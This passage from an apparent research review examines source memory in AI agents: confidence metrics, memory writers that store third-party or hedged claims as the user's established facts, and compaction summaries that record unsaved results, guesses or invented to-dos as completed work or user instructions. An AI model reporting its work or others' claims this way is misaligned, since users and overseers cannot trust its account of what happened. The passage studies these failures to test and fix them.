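Second-order AUC depends on first-order sensitivity, as Servajean and Servajean stress. An agent that barely distinguishes the classes has little information for judging its own answers. If agents B and C both used all their evidence to rate their confidence on a fine scale, B's second-order AUC would be about 0.69 and C's about 0.62. C's lower value would not mean that it is worse at judging its own reliability.

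The remedy is meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, the fraction of the available information that reaches the confidence ratings. If B's second-order AUC were 0.62 instead of 0.69, its meta-d′ would be about 0.73 and its M-ratio 0.73/1.18 = 0.62. In the tests by Servajean and Servajean, all three models had M-ratios above 0.5 but clearly below 1 on every task. Meta-d′ applies to tasks with two answers, so a test with four classes needs a separate meta-d′ for each pair of classes.

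### A word-pair test of six language models

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) applied these measures to source memory in six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 16×17B. Each trial presented a word pair, and the model had to copy the second word or, if it was missing, supply one. Later the model judged whether the word was external (from the user) or internal (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

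In the first experiment, the models judged sources immediately, and all six identified their own words every time. They did worse on the user's words, often because they had failed to copy them correctly. Gemma 3 12B made such copying errors on 63.2% of these pairs when it did everything in one reply and on 10.4% when the steps were spread over four turns. But its source accuracy on correctly copied words fell from 100% to 53.5% in the four-turn format. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect hit rate made d′ uninformative in this experiment, because only false alarms could vary.

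In the second experiment, the model completed 10 or 20 pairs before taking the source test. For each pair, it saw the first word and had to say where the second came from. In half of the conversations, it received feedback after every trial. The researchers ran 200 conversations for each model and condition and collected 72,000 source judgments. The table shows average accuracy across the six models.

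| Delayed test | User's words | Model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |

Without feedback, the models tended to credit their own words to the user, and the participants of Garrison and colleagues erred in the same direction. Feedback removed this tendency, but overall accuracy was 57% in both conditions. Treating the averages as one agent's scores, with the model's own words as the signal, gives c = 0.51 and d′ = 0.42 without feedback, and c = 0 and d′ = 0.33 with it. These averages show little change beyond the shift in criterion, although Ranjan and colleagues suggest that feedback did more.

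The averages hide large differences between models. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most models, but Llama 3.3 70B reached 2.01 on the short list and 1.62 on the long one. The bias towards the more frequent source that Ranjan and colleagues propose cannot explain the above-chance average, because the test contained equal numbers of both sources. Five models near 50% and one near 90% would produce the observed average of 57%.

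With feedback, Llama 3.3's d′ on the short list rose to 2.28, close to the maximum of 2.77 for five words per source, but its second-order AUC was 0.34, so its confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Gemma 3 12B's d′ on the short list fell to −0.95. It could still tell the sources apart to some extent, but it reversed the answers.

Llama's second-order AUC of 0.34 overstates how misleading its confidence was, because it pools both sources and feedback generally lowered confidence more for a model's own words than for the user's. Suppose a model correctly identifies all five of its own words with confidence 4 and four of the user's five words with confidence 5, and also gives confidence 5 to its one error. Its second-order AUC is 0.22, even though its confidence never varies within a source. Ranjan and colleagues attribute Llama's low value to this kind of difference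 between sources, and they found that its confidence became more informative about the user's words under feedback. A tester should therefore calculate the second-order AUC for each class as well as overall.

Across all models, confidence was very weakly related to accuracy in the delayed test. Within conversations that contained both right and wrong answers, the average difference in confidence between them was 0.001 points on the 6-point scale. Confidence ratings depended far more on which model gave them than on whether the answer was right.

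The study is the closest existing counterpart to a human source test, but it does not measure memory after compaction. The entire conversation should have been available to the model, so the delayed test resembles the full-log control, yet most of the models failed it. In a compaction study without a full-log control, a similar failure would appear to be caused by the summariser.

This reading is complicated by the context length, which the researchers left at the default of Ollama, the software that ran the models. If a conversation exceeded that default, the earliest pairs may have been cut from the model's input. That would have been closer to deleting the log than to adding a delay.

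The test also had no foils, since every word came from a studied pair, so the study cannot separate missing events from misattributed ones or supply the data for a processing tree. The task compares copying a word with supplying one, which covers only part of the distinction between reported and self-generated events, and it includes nothing that corresponds to a plan. The six models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Their results show that such failures are possible but do not predict how often current agents make them.

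### Where to get graded evidence

A tester can get graded evidence from an agent's stated confidence, the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, or repeated sampling.

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to collect, but a model may use little of the scale. On one task, Mistral-Medium used essentially only two of the five levels that Servajean and Servajean offered it. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d′ across different scales because the design of a scale may affect the result. Stated confidence is still worth measuring because the agent would report it to a user who asked whether the backup had really run.

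Answer probabilities don't depend on how the model describes its own certainty. For a source question with lettered options, the log-odds

ln(p_performed / p_planned)

places each event directly on the scale from planned to performed. The tester averages it over the rotated option orders. Cacioli cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which probabilities of this kind separated right from wrong answers better than confidence expressed in words. Many commercial services do not reveal them, however. If a model reasons at length before it answers, the probability of the final letter may also be close to 1 whatever doubts came up along the way.

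Repeated sampling works without access to probabilities. The tester asks the same question 20 times in fresh copies and uses the share of "performed" answers as the rating. For a one-letter answer without prior reasoning, this share estimates the letter's probability with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. When the model reasons first, the share also reflects how often different lines of reasoning lead to different classes, which the final letter's probability does not.

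Both methods require the tester to keep the temperature fixed, since this setting controls how randomly a model chooses words. When Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the threshold moved, but the AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models had not become more knowledgeable. The accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 on the trivia questions fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest.

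## Reported claims stored as established facts

Besides compacting its history during a task, an agent may keep notes for later tasks. After a conversation, a model called a memory writer turns the messages into short entries for these notes. If the writer stores the user's remark about staging as "Staging runs the new version", the entry no longer shows that the claim came from the user. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) uses the term factwashing for rewrites that keep a claim but drop who said it, how sure they were or when it held. Several studies from 2026 measure how often this happens, mostly by examining the stored text instead of questioning the agent.

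### One claim from two sources

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthMem-Bench, a set of paired histories in which the same claim comes from different sources. The researchers inserted a short exchange into each of 50 customer-service conversations. In one example, the user asks about a cancellation policy, and the tool's reply adds that a third-party report gives the user's home city as Asterhaven, an invented name. In the paired version, the user says "My home city is Asterhaven" and the tool's reply covers only the policy. The rest of the conversation is identical. The researchers did this with seven kinds of claim for each conversation, including third-party reports about the user, procedures from outside sources and suggestions by the assistant, which makes 350 pairs.

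In the answer key, the Asterhaven claim is a reported event in both versions, and only the channel differs. Most errors in the benchmark are therefore about who made a claim.

The study ran every history through seven memory-writing prompts on each of seven models, giving 49 combinations. Five of the prompts adapt the instructions of widely used memory tools (two versions of mem0, plus LangMem, Graphiti and Letta), one is the researchers' own prompt in the style of mem0, and one is a minimal control. The study did not run the tools, so the results apply to their instructions, not the complete products.

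A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then read all the entries from each history. For a claim that did not come from the user, it chose one of three outcomes:

- omitted, if no entry expresses the complete claim;
- preserved, if every entry with the claim keeps its source or its uncertainty;
- upgraded, if at least one entry presents the claim as the user's own fact, preference or decision, or as a standing rule.

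For claims that the user did make, the judge recorded only whether an entry contained them.

The judge did not know which writer had produced the entries. As a check, Qwen3.7-Max rejudged 8,686 of the 44,100 cases, with difficult ones overrepresented, and agreed with the judge on 84.6% (kappa 0.76). A third model ruled on the disagreements. Using the majority verdict would have changed 253 outcomes and raised the overall upgrade rate from 17.8% to 18.0%.

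### Upgrades among the claims that survive

Averaged over the 49 combinations, writers omitted 74.0% of the claims that did not come from the user, upgraded 17.8% to established facts, and preserved the source of 8.2%. When the user had made the same claims, writers stored 61.5% of them. The source evidently affected which claims the writers stored, but they usually left it out of the stored text.

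The 17.8% is a share of all claims, including those the writers omitted. The writers stored only 26.0% of the claims and upgraded about 68% of those. Zhan and colleagues give this conditional rate for each combination. The last column below pools their counts for each model (for GPT-5.5, 128 upgrades among 274 stored claims).

| Model | Claims stored | Upgraded, share of all claims | Upgraded, share of stored claims |
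|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 5.2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.7% | 6.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6% | 16.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.8% | 20.2% | 85% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8% | 20.7% | 56% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 34.4% | 25.5% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 30.4% | 77% |
| All | 26.0% | 17.8% | 68% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash is in the middle of the ranking by all claims but last in the ranking by stored claims, while GLM-5.2 rises from fifth to third. The two GPT models come first in both rankings, mainly because they stored so few claims. When they stored a claim from someone other than the user, they upgraded it to an established fact nearly half the time.

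The order of the writing prompts changes even more when the upgrade rate is computed over stored claims instead of all claims. The classic mem0 prompt has the lowest rate over all claims, 7.6%. It tells the writer to ignore tool outputs, where most of these claims appeared, so writers stored only 196 of 2,450 claims, but they upgraded 186 of those (95%). GPT-5.5 stored no claims with this prompt, which is why that combination is the only one of the 49 without upgrades. The LangMem prompt has more than twice the rate over all claims, 16.0%, but writers using it upgraded only 47% of the claims they stored.

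The wording of the prompts explains much of this. LangMem's prompt instructs the writer to add caveats to reported or uncertain information. The newer mem0 prompt instructs it to attribute information correctly, and writers using that prompt upgraded 50% of the claims they stored to established facts. The researchers' mem0-style prompt forbids adding source metadata, and writers using it upgraded 96%.

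These conditional rates compare writers on different sets of surviving claims. Writers upgraded 86% of the outside procedures they stored but 21% of the outside suggestions about what the user might like, so a writer that kept more suggestions would look more careful.

### Asking the writer to keep the source

Starting from the minimal prompt, Zhan and colleagues reduced omissions by marking the claim in the history and telling the writer to store it. The share of claims stored rose from 25.3% to 83.5%, and upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8% of all claims. Many of the omitted claims would evidently also have lost their source if stored.

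A second version of the prompt kept the marking and also told the writers to distinguish in every entry between what the user stated, what an assistant suggested, what a tool or third party reported, and what remained uncertain. The writers stored almost as many claims (82.5%) but upgraded only 9.9% of all claims, or 12% of the stored ones. The table shows upgrades as a share of stored claims.

| Model | Claim marked | Claim marked, source requested |
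|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 11% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69% | 37% |

For most of these models, whether the prompt asks for the source seems to matter more than which model is used. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall upgrade rate under the ordinary prompts and the lowest with the source instruction. GPT-5.4 mini, however, still upgraded more than a third of its stored claims, which fits Zhan and colleagues' conclusion that the main vulnerability lies in the underlying model.

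The experiment did not test the source instruction without also marking a claim. In a real conversation nobody marks the claim that will matter later, so the instruction has to work on dozens of statements at once. With the LangMem and newer mem0 prompts, which contain milder versions of the instruction and no marking, about half of the stored claims were still recorded as established facts.

### What agents do with the entries

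The benchmark also measures whether a lost source changes later actions. An agent receives one memory entry and a request that depends on it, such as a booking that needs the user's home city. The request omits the city, so the agent has to take it from memory or ask. Using the stored value counts as correct if the user supplied it and as unauthorised if someone else did. A program checks the exact tool call. No agent produced the right value without memory.

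| What the agent received | Used the claim, other source | Used the claim, user's own |
|---|---|---|
| Flat entry | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Entry that states its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Flat entry with a label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Entry that states its source, with a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The figures in the first row are nearly equal by design, because both members of a pair gave the agent the same text. The second row is more informative. The wording of its entries differed as clearly as "A third-party report says" and "The user stated", yet the agents used the outside claims only 13 points less often than the user's own. If a test checked only the stored text, these entries would score as fully correct on source.

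The labels ("Authorized", "Attested" or "Unendorsed") separated the two cases far better. However, they came with a short policy on what each label permits, and the entries that gave the source in words had no such policy, so it is unclear whether the label or the policy made the difference.

In a final test, the researchers ran the whole process from conversation to action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the entries and later acted on them. Qwen3.7-Max read the original conversation and picked the message each entry came from, and a program turned that message's role into a label. Without labels, the agent made unauthorised use of 59 of the 350 outside claims, or 42% of the 139 it had stored. With labels it made none, and authorised uses went from 139 to 140 of 350. If the 50 base conversations are treated as the independent units, zero errors are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

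Qwen3.7-Max could assign the labels because it had the full log. A system that adds them after discarding the log would have to infer the source from the entry, which is impossible for a flat entry.

### Hedges and attributions in memory products

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested actual memory products on a much smaller scale. Kwon wrote five short remarks, all with the invented news that an employee called Alice had become an administrator. mem0 and LangMem, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write memories, turned all five into statements without attribution, such as "Alice was promoted to admin last week."

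A control system that stored messages verbatim never lost the attribution. This result was almost guaranteed, because the system put the speaker's role before each message and the scoring program counted the role as an attribution.

Kwon then ran mem0 with four models as the writer and checked each entry for a word expressing uncertainty and for an attribution.

| Model writing for mem0 | Entries without a hedge | Entries without an attribution |
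|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Kwon concludes, mainly from the hedge column, that consolidation removes hedges whichever model does the writing. However, the five remarks are casual in tone, such as an aside that Alice "made admin last Friday", and none expresses doubt, so a faithful entry would contain no hedge either. The attribution column is better evidence because someone did make each remark, but five remarks per model are too few to rank the models.

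A test of Zep, a hosted service that stores memories as a graph of facts, used hedged remarks about twelve invented people. Zep stored none of the 12 "probably" remarks as unqualified facts, but it did so with 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to somebody. It kept the original messages next to these facts, so an agent could recover the source if it looked there. In *FACTWASH*, a program flagged mem0's entries for 5 of 8 pieces of hedged hearsay.

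Both studies detect hedges and attributions with word lists, and Kwon tested how well such lists work. On text that independent annotators had marked, the lists found 94% of negations but only 49% of attributions, because no list covers every way to attribute a claim. The score overstates the loss if a list misses an attribution in a stored entry, and the program does not count the loss if the list misses the attribution in the original message.

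Kwon also tried a remedy, prompting the writer to keep any hedge or attribution and never turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. An agent deciding on access requests then wrongly approved 10% of them based on hearsay, down from 45%, and referred 70% to a human, up from 35%. The writer still recorded confident statements as confident, and the agent still acted on them. But keeping a hedge does not always help, because four of five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the plain statement, though they usually discounted "probably".

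These tests use invented remarks, so they do not show how common the problem is in ordinary use. *FACTWASH* reports a blind-labelled collection of memory entries in which factwashing accounted for 55% of the bad entries from conversational hearsay and 7% of those from business email. Kwon's later paper cites these numbers as shares of all entries, which is a much stronger claim. They are probably shares of bad entries, because *FACTWASH* also mentions 29 bad entries, 27 of which contained something the source did not support, leaving two, or 7%.

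Unsupported additions also occur in other natural data. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined two collections of memory entries and found no support in the earlier history for roughly a fifth of them. Some of these entries combined separate facts into a relation, or changed an event's status, without support from the history. These errors go beyond lost sources, and a test that only follows known claims into memory will not detect them.

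### Labelled fields and parentheses

A recorded source can also disappear when a later step shortens the note. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the form of the note affects this. He wrote 60 claims, from topics such as medicine, scheduling and news, in two forms with identical content. One form put the source and certainty in labelled fields below the claim. In a note about a patient's penicillin allergy, for example, the SOURCE field named the patient's adult son, and the CERTAINTY field noted that nobody had checked the report against the records.

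The other form put the same words in parentheses after the claim. A model then compressed the note together with seven unrelated ones into at most 25 words, or at most 12. The seven other notes and their order were the same for both forms. Another call to the same model served as a blind reader. It received only the compressed text and the claim to look for, and decided whether the text presented the claim as qualified, presented it as established fact or did not contain it.

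With three runs per claim and limit, each form had 360 trials on each model. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Outcome | Labelled fields | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 109 | 52 |
| Established fact | 52 | 80 |
| Absent | 199 | 228 |

Labelled fields kept the qualification in 30.3% of trials, compared with 14.4% for parentheses, a gain of 15.8 points. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rates were 56.1% and 40.8%, a gain of 15.3 points. Among the claims that survived on Haiku, 61% of those in parentheses were stored as established fact, compared with 32% of those in labelled fields. Haiku also dropped fewer claims in labelled fields than in parentheses, while Sonnet dropped about the same number of each.

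Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. The gain was 15.6 points, and the labelled form did better on 38 claims and worse on one.

The reason the labelled form helps is less certain. Kwon compared six forms and found that adding labels raised retention, as measured by the blind reader, by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Lengthening the parentheses with an empty sentence helped neither model. Stating the source in full sentences added 12.5 points on Haiku and almost nothing on Sonnet. Overall, notes in full sentences did about as well as notes with labels, so the advice for both models is to state the source explicitly, in either form. Labels also let a program check whether they are still there.

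#### Ten claims and a faulty scorer

Kwon's first version of this experiment used only ten claims, all about office work. It showed a gain of 3.7 points on the same two models and word limits, with intervals that included zero. He concluded from the ten-claim data that the effect disappears when each claim counts as one observation, and that it exists in some Claude models but not in others. He later withdrew both conclusions. The models had not changed between the two versions. A test of source memory that uses many runs of a few events can lead to wrong conclusions in the same way.

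The scoring program also discarded some of the clearest positive results. The blind reader had to reply in JSON, a strict data format, and when a compressed note contained two signs of doubt, the reader often listed both in a way that broke the format. The program could not read the reply and counted the qualification as lost. This affected 6% of trials, more of them with parentheses than with labelled fields, which made labelled fields look better than they were. In an early version of the experiment, the gain fell from 9.3 to 4.0 points after Kwon fixed the program and ran it again. The main results above come from the corrected program. Kwon now saves every raw reply and reports how many the program had trouble reading. A tester should do the same separately for each condition, since unreadable replies can favour one condition over another.

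The remaining weakness is the reader, because each model judged text it had compressed itself. Haiku later judged 1,941 of the texts again and agreed with the original verdicts 98% of the time, but both judges were Claude models. Kwon also labelled 50 texts by hand and agreed with the reader on 43 (kappa 0.75). That sample was too small to settle the matter, since the interval for how much the choice of scorer changes the gain runs from −15.9 to +16.0 points, about the size of the gain itself.

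#### Where labelled fields fail

The labelled form did worst on claims with conflicting sources, such as a client relationship that the sales team assigned to Helsinki and the account plan assigned to Berlin. Both attributions had to share one source field, which turned it back into a crowded clause. Several source fields might solve this, but Kwon has not tested them.

Fields can also be lost in later processing. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar entries and rebuilt their metadata from a fixed list of fields. The merge silently dropped any information about origin that was not on the list, including the number of earlier entries supporting each merged one. Nobody reading the text of the entries would have noticed, because only the metadata had changed. The developers now run an automatic test that this information survives every merge.

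### What the three outcomes leave out

The outcomes in AuthMem-Bench and in Kwon's experiment separate event memory from source memory. "Omitted" and "absent" are failures of event memory. "Preserved" and "qualified" mean that the claim survived with its source information, while "upgraded" and "established fact" mean that it survived without it. These last two outcomes include both missing and false sources, though. "The user's home city is Asterhaven" gives no source, while "The user said that their home city is Asterhaven" gives a false one. An agent has some reason to check the first, but nothing in the second suggests that its source is wrong.

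Neither test includes foils, which are claims that never appeared in the history, so neither shows how often the judge or reader mistakes a vaguely similar entry for a match. Deciding whether a claim is present can be hard. In five of his seven disagreements with the reader, Kwon had marked a claim as absent although its content was in the text. Adding a few foils would show how often the reader makes the opposite mistake.

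The results also cannot separate source memory from a fixed writing style. A writer that began every entry with "According to an unconfirmed report" would show no upgrades and full retention of the user's own claims on AuthMem-Bench, although its entries would contain no source information. The upgrade rate among stored claims works like a false-alarm rate, since it is the share of other people's claims that the writer presents as the user's. The matching hit rate, the share of the user's own claims that the writer presents as the user's, is missing, so neither d′ nor the criterion can be calculated. The entries needed for the hit rate already exist, and the judge would only have to classify the source in the user's histories as well.

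Matched statements offer a simple way to count errors in both directions. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) gave writers pairs such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the writer changed the first to the plain "works" and kept the second as it was, and the reverse never happened. The wording also affected a later reader, GLM-5.2, which acted without asking the user on 64% of entries with "works" and 40% of those with "is working".

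Finally, these tests include no events the agent performed and no plans of its own. The closest material in AuthMem-Bench is the assistant's suggestions. Writers stored 27% of these suggestions and presented 47% of the stored ones as the user's decisions. The migration agent, for example, could propose deleting `legacy_coupons` and later read that the user had decided to delete it.

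## Plans and inferences recorded as completed or observed

Several 2026 works examine what happens to an agent's own actions, guesses and intentions when compaction occurs mid-task.

### A script that stopped before saving

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a summary that presented unsaved results as confirmed. On 11 July 2026, Claude Code ran a Python script that sent a series of queries to an online service and was meant to save the answers to a file. The answers to two queries, A1 and A2, appeared in the terminal, but a time limit then stopped the script before it had saved anything. The exit code, 143, showed that the system had terminated it. The summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with their results, and did not mention the termination.

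A new session, running Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.7, continued from this summary and treated both results as data. The author and Claude in a separate chat did the same when the author mentioned the results there. When the author opened the output file, it contained eleven failed queries and no successful ones. The table classifies each step from the point of view of the agent that had to remember it.

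| Step | Class | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the script, and the system stops it | performed (failed) | the summary leaves out the termination |
| The terminal displays answers to A1 and A2 | reported, by a tool | the summary lists both queries as completed |
| The script will save the answers | planned | the next session proceeds as if the answers were safe |
| The summary passes the results to a new session | reported, by the earlier session | the new session uses them without checking the file |
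| The author mentions the results in a chat | reported, by the user | the chat model accepts them without asking for the file |

The serious error is in the third row. Both queries had produced answers on the screen, so "A1 completed" is not clearly false, but it omits a fact the next session needed, which is that nobody had saved the answers. The paper recommends attaching each command's exit code to its output and marking results as unconfirmed when the code indicates a failure.

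This is a single case reported by one author. The paper doesn't explain how the output file could list eleven failed queries if the script died before writing to it. Another run may have written the file, in which case the file doesn't show what happened to A1 and A2. The paper also counts three other incidents as the same failure, including a database synchronisation that had silently failed for twenty days, but doesn't describe compaction in any of them. It calls the failure reproducible and lists steps to reproduce it, but doesn't report a second attempt.

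A tester could easily build a controlled version from four logs with identical terminal output, one for each combination of exit code (0 or 143) and whether a later directory listing includes the output file. If all four summaries read "A1 and A2 completed", the summariser is using neither signal.

### Two hundred interrupted tasks

*CompAct-Bench* measures, on a larger scale, how well agents finish tasks after compaction. It has 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks, each of which an agent had solved in all three runs without compaction. The researchers took one successful run per task and cut it off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. Twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. A fixed agent continued three times from each summary, with no more actions than the successful run took to finish from that point.

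The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5. The tight limit on actions may have caused some of the failures, since even an agent with its full history might take a few more steps than it did the first time.

The results depended heavily on what the agent could rediscover on its own. The table compares the success rates of agents that continued from a summary and agents that received no record of the earlier steps.

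| Point of compaction | Search, no record | Search, summary | Coding, no record | Coding, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of steps | 26.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% of steps | 15.4% | 42.6% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% of steps | 7.4% | 34.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Early in a task, the summary did not help the coding agents. They could recover much of their progress from the files, as Salle and colleagues' agents could. Later summaries did help, probably because they included information missing from the repository, such as rejected ideas and next steps. A search agent leaves no files behind, and the summary helped it at every stage.

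### An inventory written before the summary

To find out what the summaries lost, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol read each history up to the cut and list everything the agent needed to continue. As with the answer key, the annotator worked without seeing any summary. An inventory contained 27.9 units on average, in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Factual content | names, values, evidence | 38.4% |
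| Constraints and goals | targets, prohibitions | 20.7% |
| Execution progress | completed and pending actions, tests | 24.4% |
| Epistemic status | what is confirmed, rejected, supposed or unresolved | 16.5% |

GPT-5.6-Sol then compared each summary with the frozen inventory. Overall, it marked 69.1% of units as preserved, 25.3% as omitted, 5.6% as distorted and 0.1% as uncertain. An average summary therefore dropped about seven units and distorted one or two. Among the units that survived in some form, about 7.5% were distorted (5.6 / 74.7). The omission rate overstates what the agent lacked, because the agent kept the original task prompt, which sometimes contained an omitted unit.

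About two fifths of the units concern the distinctions that a source test measures. Execution progress separates performed events from planned ones, and epistemic status separates what the agent had established from what it supposed. But the published shares pool all four dimensions, so a misquoted number and a plan recorded as finished both count as distorted. The inventory also has no dimension for who said or did something, and there are no foils. The paper reports a manual review of a subset of the annotations but no rate of agreement.

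A second set of labels gives more information about the direction of the errors. "Premature commitment" means that a summary states an unresolved hypothesis as a settled conclusion, so it records an inference as an observation. It occurred in 56.7% of the runs that failed early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. "Progress/state loss" occurred in 55.2% and 44.6% of the same groups. That label covers any incorrect account of completed or pending work, including errors that would lead an agent to skip its tests and errors that would lead it to run them twice.

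These rates cover only failed runs, so they do not measure how often successful runs contained the same errors. To turn the inventory into a source score, the annotator would only have to record each unit's channel and status and the class the summary's wording conveys. The result would be a confusion table with a separate cell for plans recorded as performed.

### One guess in twelve summaries

The individual cases in *CompAct-Bench* were chosen because they show the mechanism clearly, and they include errors that the share of distorted units would not reveal. One search task asked about a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name, in a town whose history went back to the second half of the 19th century. Early on, the agent included "gold rush town" in a search, although the question doesn't mention a gold rush. All twelve summaries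 treated the gold rush as part of the task. In the terms of a source test, they attributed the agent's inference to the user.

Just before the cut, the agent had also found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which matched two clues and contradicted two others. In the original run, the agent did not accept this school and went on to find the right answer. GLM 5.3 Flash's summary listed Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that continued from that summary submitted a wrong answer after two actions.

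Four of the summaries recorded the doubt, noting that "Emmanuel" is Hebrew or that Warrnambool was not a typical gold-rush town, but agents that continued from them searched for longer and still gave wrong answers. Many settled on Columba Catholic College, which has a Latin name and stands in a real gold-rush town but was formed by merging three schools, not two. The invented clue probably made that answer more attractive.

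An agent that keeps notes about a user can make a similar mistake. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users over time, forbids this in its instructions for writing memories. The writer must never store the assistant's own speculation or the premise of a question, so "is my shoe broken?" must not become "the shoe is broken". A simple test would be to plant such questions in a log and count how many of their premises appear in the summary as facts.

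In another search task, the agent was looking for an article with seven authors. It found one that matched a rare clue but had eight, and decided to look elsewhere. All twelve summaries contained the same fact and differed only in the interpretation they gave. The table shows how the summaries recorded this and what happened next.

| How the summary records the article | Summaries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
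| rejected, so the search should continue elsewhere | 3 | all succeeded |
| has eight authors instead of seven, with no next step | 1 | succeeded |
| still a candidate that needs checking | 8 | 3 succeeded, 5 ran out of actions |

The sample is small. If the wording made no difference, all four summaries in the first two rows would still be among the seven successes about 7% of the time. The case still shows why an answer key should list the agent's conclusions separately from reported events. Every summary preserved the reported event, "The article has eight authors." The rejection is the agent's own conclusion, and all twelve summaries would get full marks under a key that lists only the fact.

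A summariser's own inference can also help when it is labelled as one. In a third case, the agent had run 145 rounds of searches without finding a candidate. GPT-5.6-Sol's summary of that history identified a search result the agent had never opened as the probable solution and marked it as still needing confirmation. The next agent confirmed it in three actions.

### Failed actions traced back to the summary

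Min and Chen instead started from failed tasks and worked back to the summary. They had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. They excluded nine of the 44 failed runs because the task's reference solution was faulty. For each of the remaining 35, language models following a written protocol identified the action that caused the failure and checked whether it carried out a particular summary entry. The action did so in 29 runs.

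| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The entry rewrites the user's instruction | 15 | The user wants to send a friend the movie titles the friend asked for. The to-do mentions only a movie list, and the agent sends every title. |
| The entry invents something to deliver | 5 | The user asks for a refund. The to-do adds a report on the transaction, and the agent submits an answer that the task does not want. |
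| The entry contradicts a tool output | 3 | The summary gives a payment of $531 that differs from the transactions in the app. |
| Other entries | 6 | The summary presents a partial result as complete or repeats an earlier choice. |
| The failure is unrelated to the summary | 6 | |

In the first two patterns, the summariser recorded its inference about what the user wanted as an instruction, and the agent carried it out as if the user had asked for it. Of the 29 entries, 22 had no support in any earlier tool output, three contradicted an earlier output, and four were supported.

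The analysis does not compare the figure of 29 out of 35 with the rate in successful runs. Successful runs probably follow summary entries just as often, because an agent takes most of its directions from the summary after compaction. The 35 runs are also not independent, since nine came from variants of a single task. If each combination of task type and pattern is counted once, 15 of 19 cases follow an entry.

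Min and Chen followed entries from one summary to the next. Of the unsupported decisions and to-dos, 20.5% reappeared in the following summary and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Each summary still contained about four unsupported entries because the summariser wrote new ones every time. This seems to be evidence against the idea that a plan becomes more like a memory of an action each time it is restated, as imagined actions did for Goff and Roediger's participants, but the matching required nearly identical text. A plan that changed from "run the tests" to "tests run" between two summaries would count as one entry that disappeared and another that was new.

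### What removing unsupported entries changed

Min and Chen propose a remedy, source-judged compaction, that deletes unsupported entries before the agent sees the summary. A program splits the summary into entries and retrieves the tool outputs most relevant to each. A judge model called Jev then estimates the probability that the entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary. The program removes entries below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows the results for AppWorld and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks.

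| Tasks and agent | Solved in all three runs, before | After | Average success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% |

The gains in the first column of results are 15 and 12 more tasks solved every time, out of AppWorld's 168 test tasks. On OfficeBench's 95 tasks, the gains are five and two, which could easily be chance. The choice of judge also mattered. In three of the four settings, the share of tasks solved every time was lower when the summarising model judged its own entries than when nothing was deleted.

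In one task, deleting an entry from the summary helped. The user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, except that they had not meditated today. The summary recorded a decision to omit meditation. With that entry present, the agent deleted the meditation line in two of three runs, when it should have changed the answer to "no", and succeeded in the third. Without the entry, it went back to the original instruction and succeeded every time.

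### Support by evidence and the correct class

A summary entry can name the wrong source even when the log supports its content, and it can name the right source without that support. The migration log contains an example of each.

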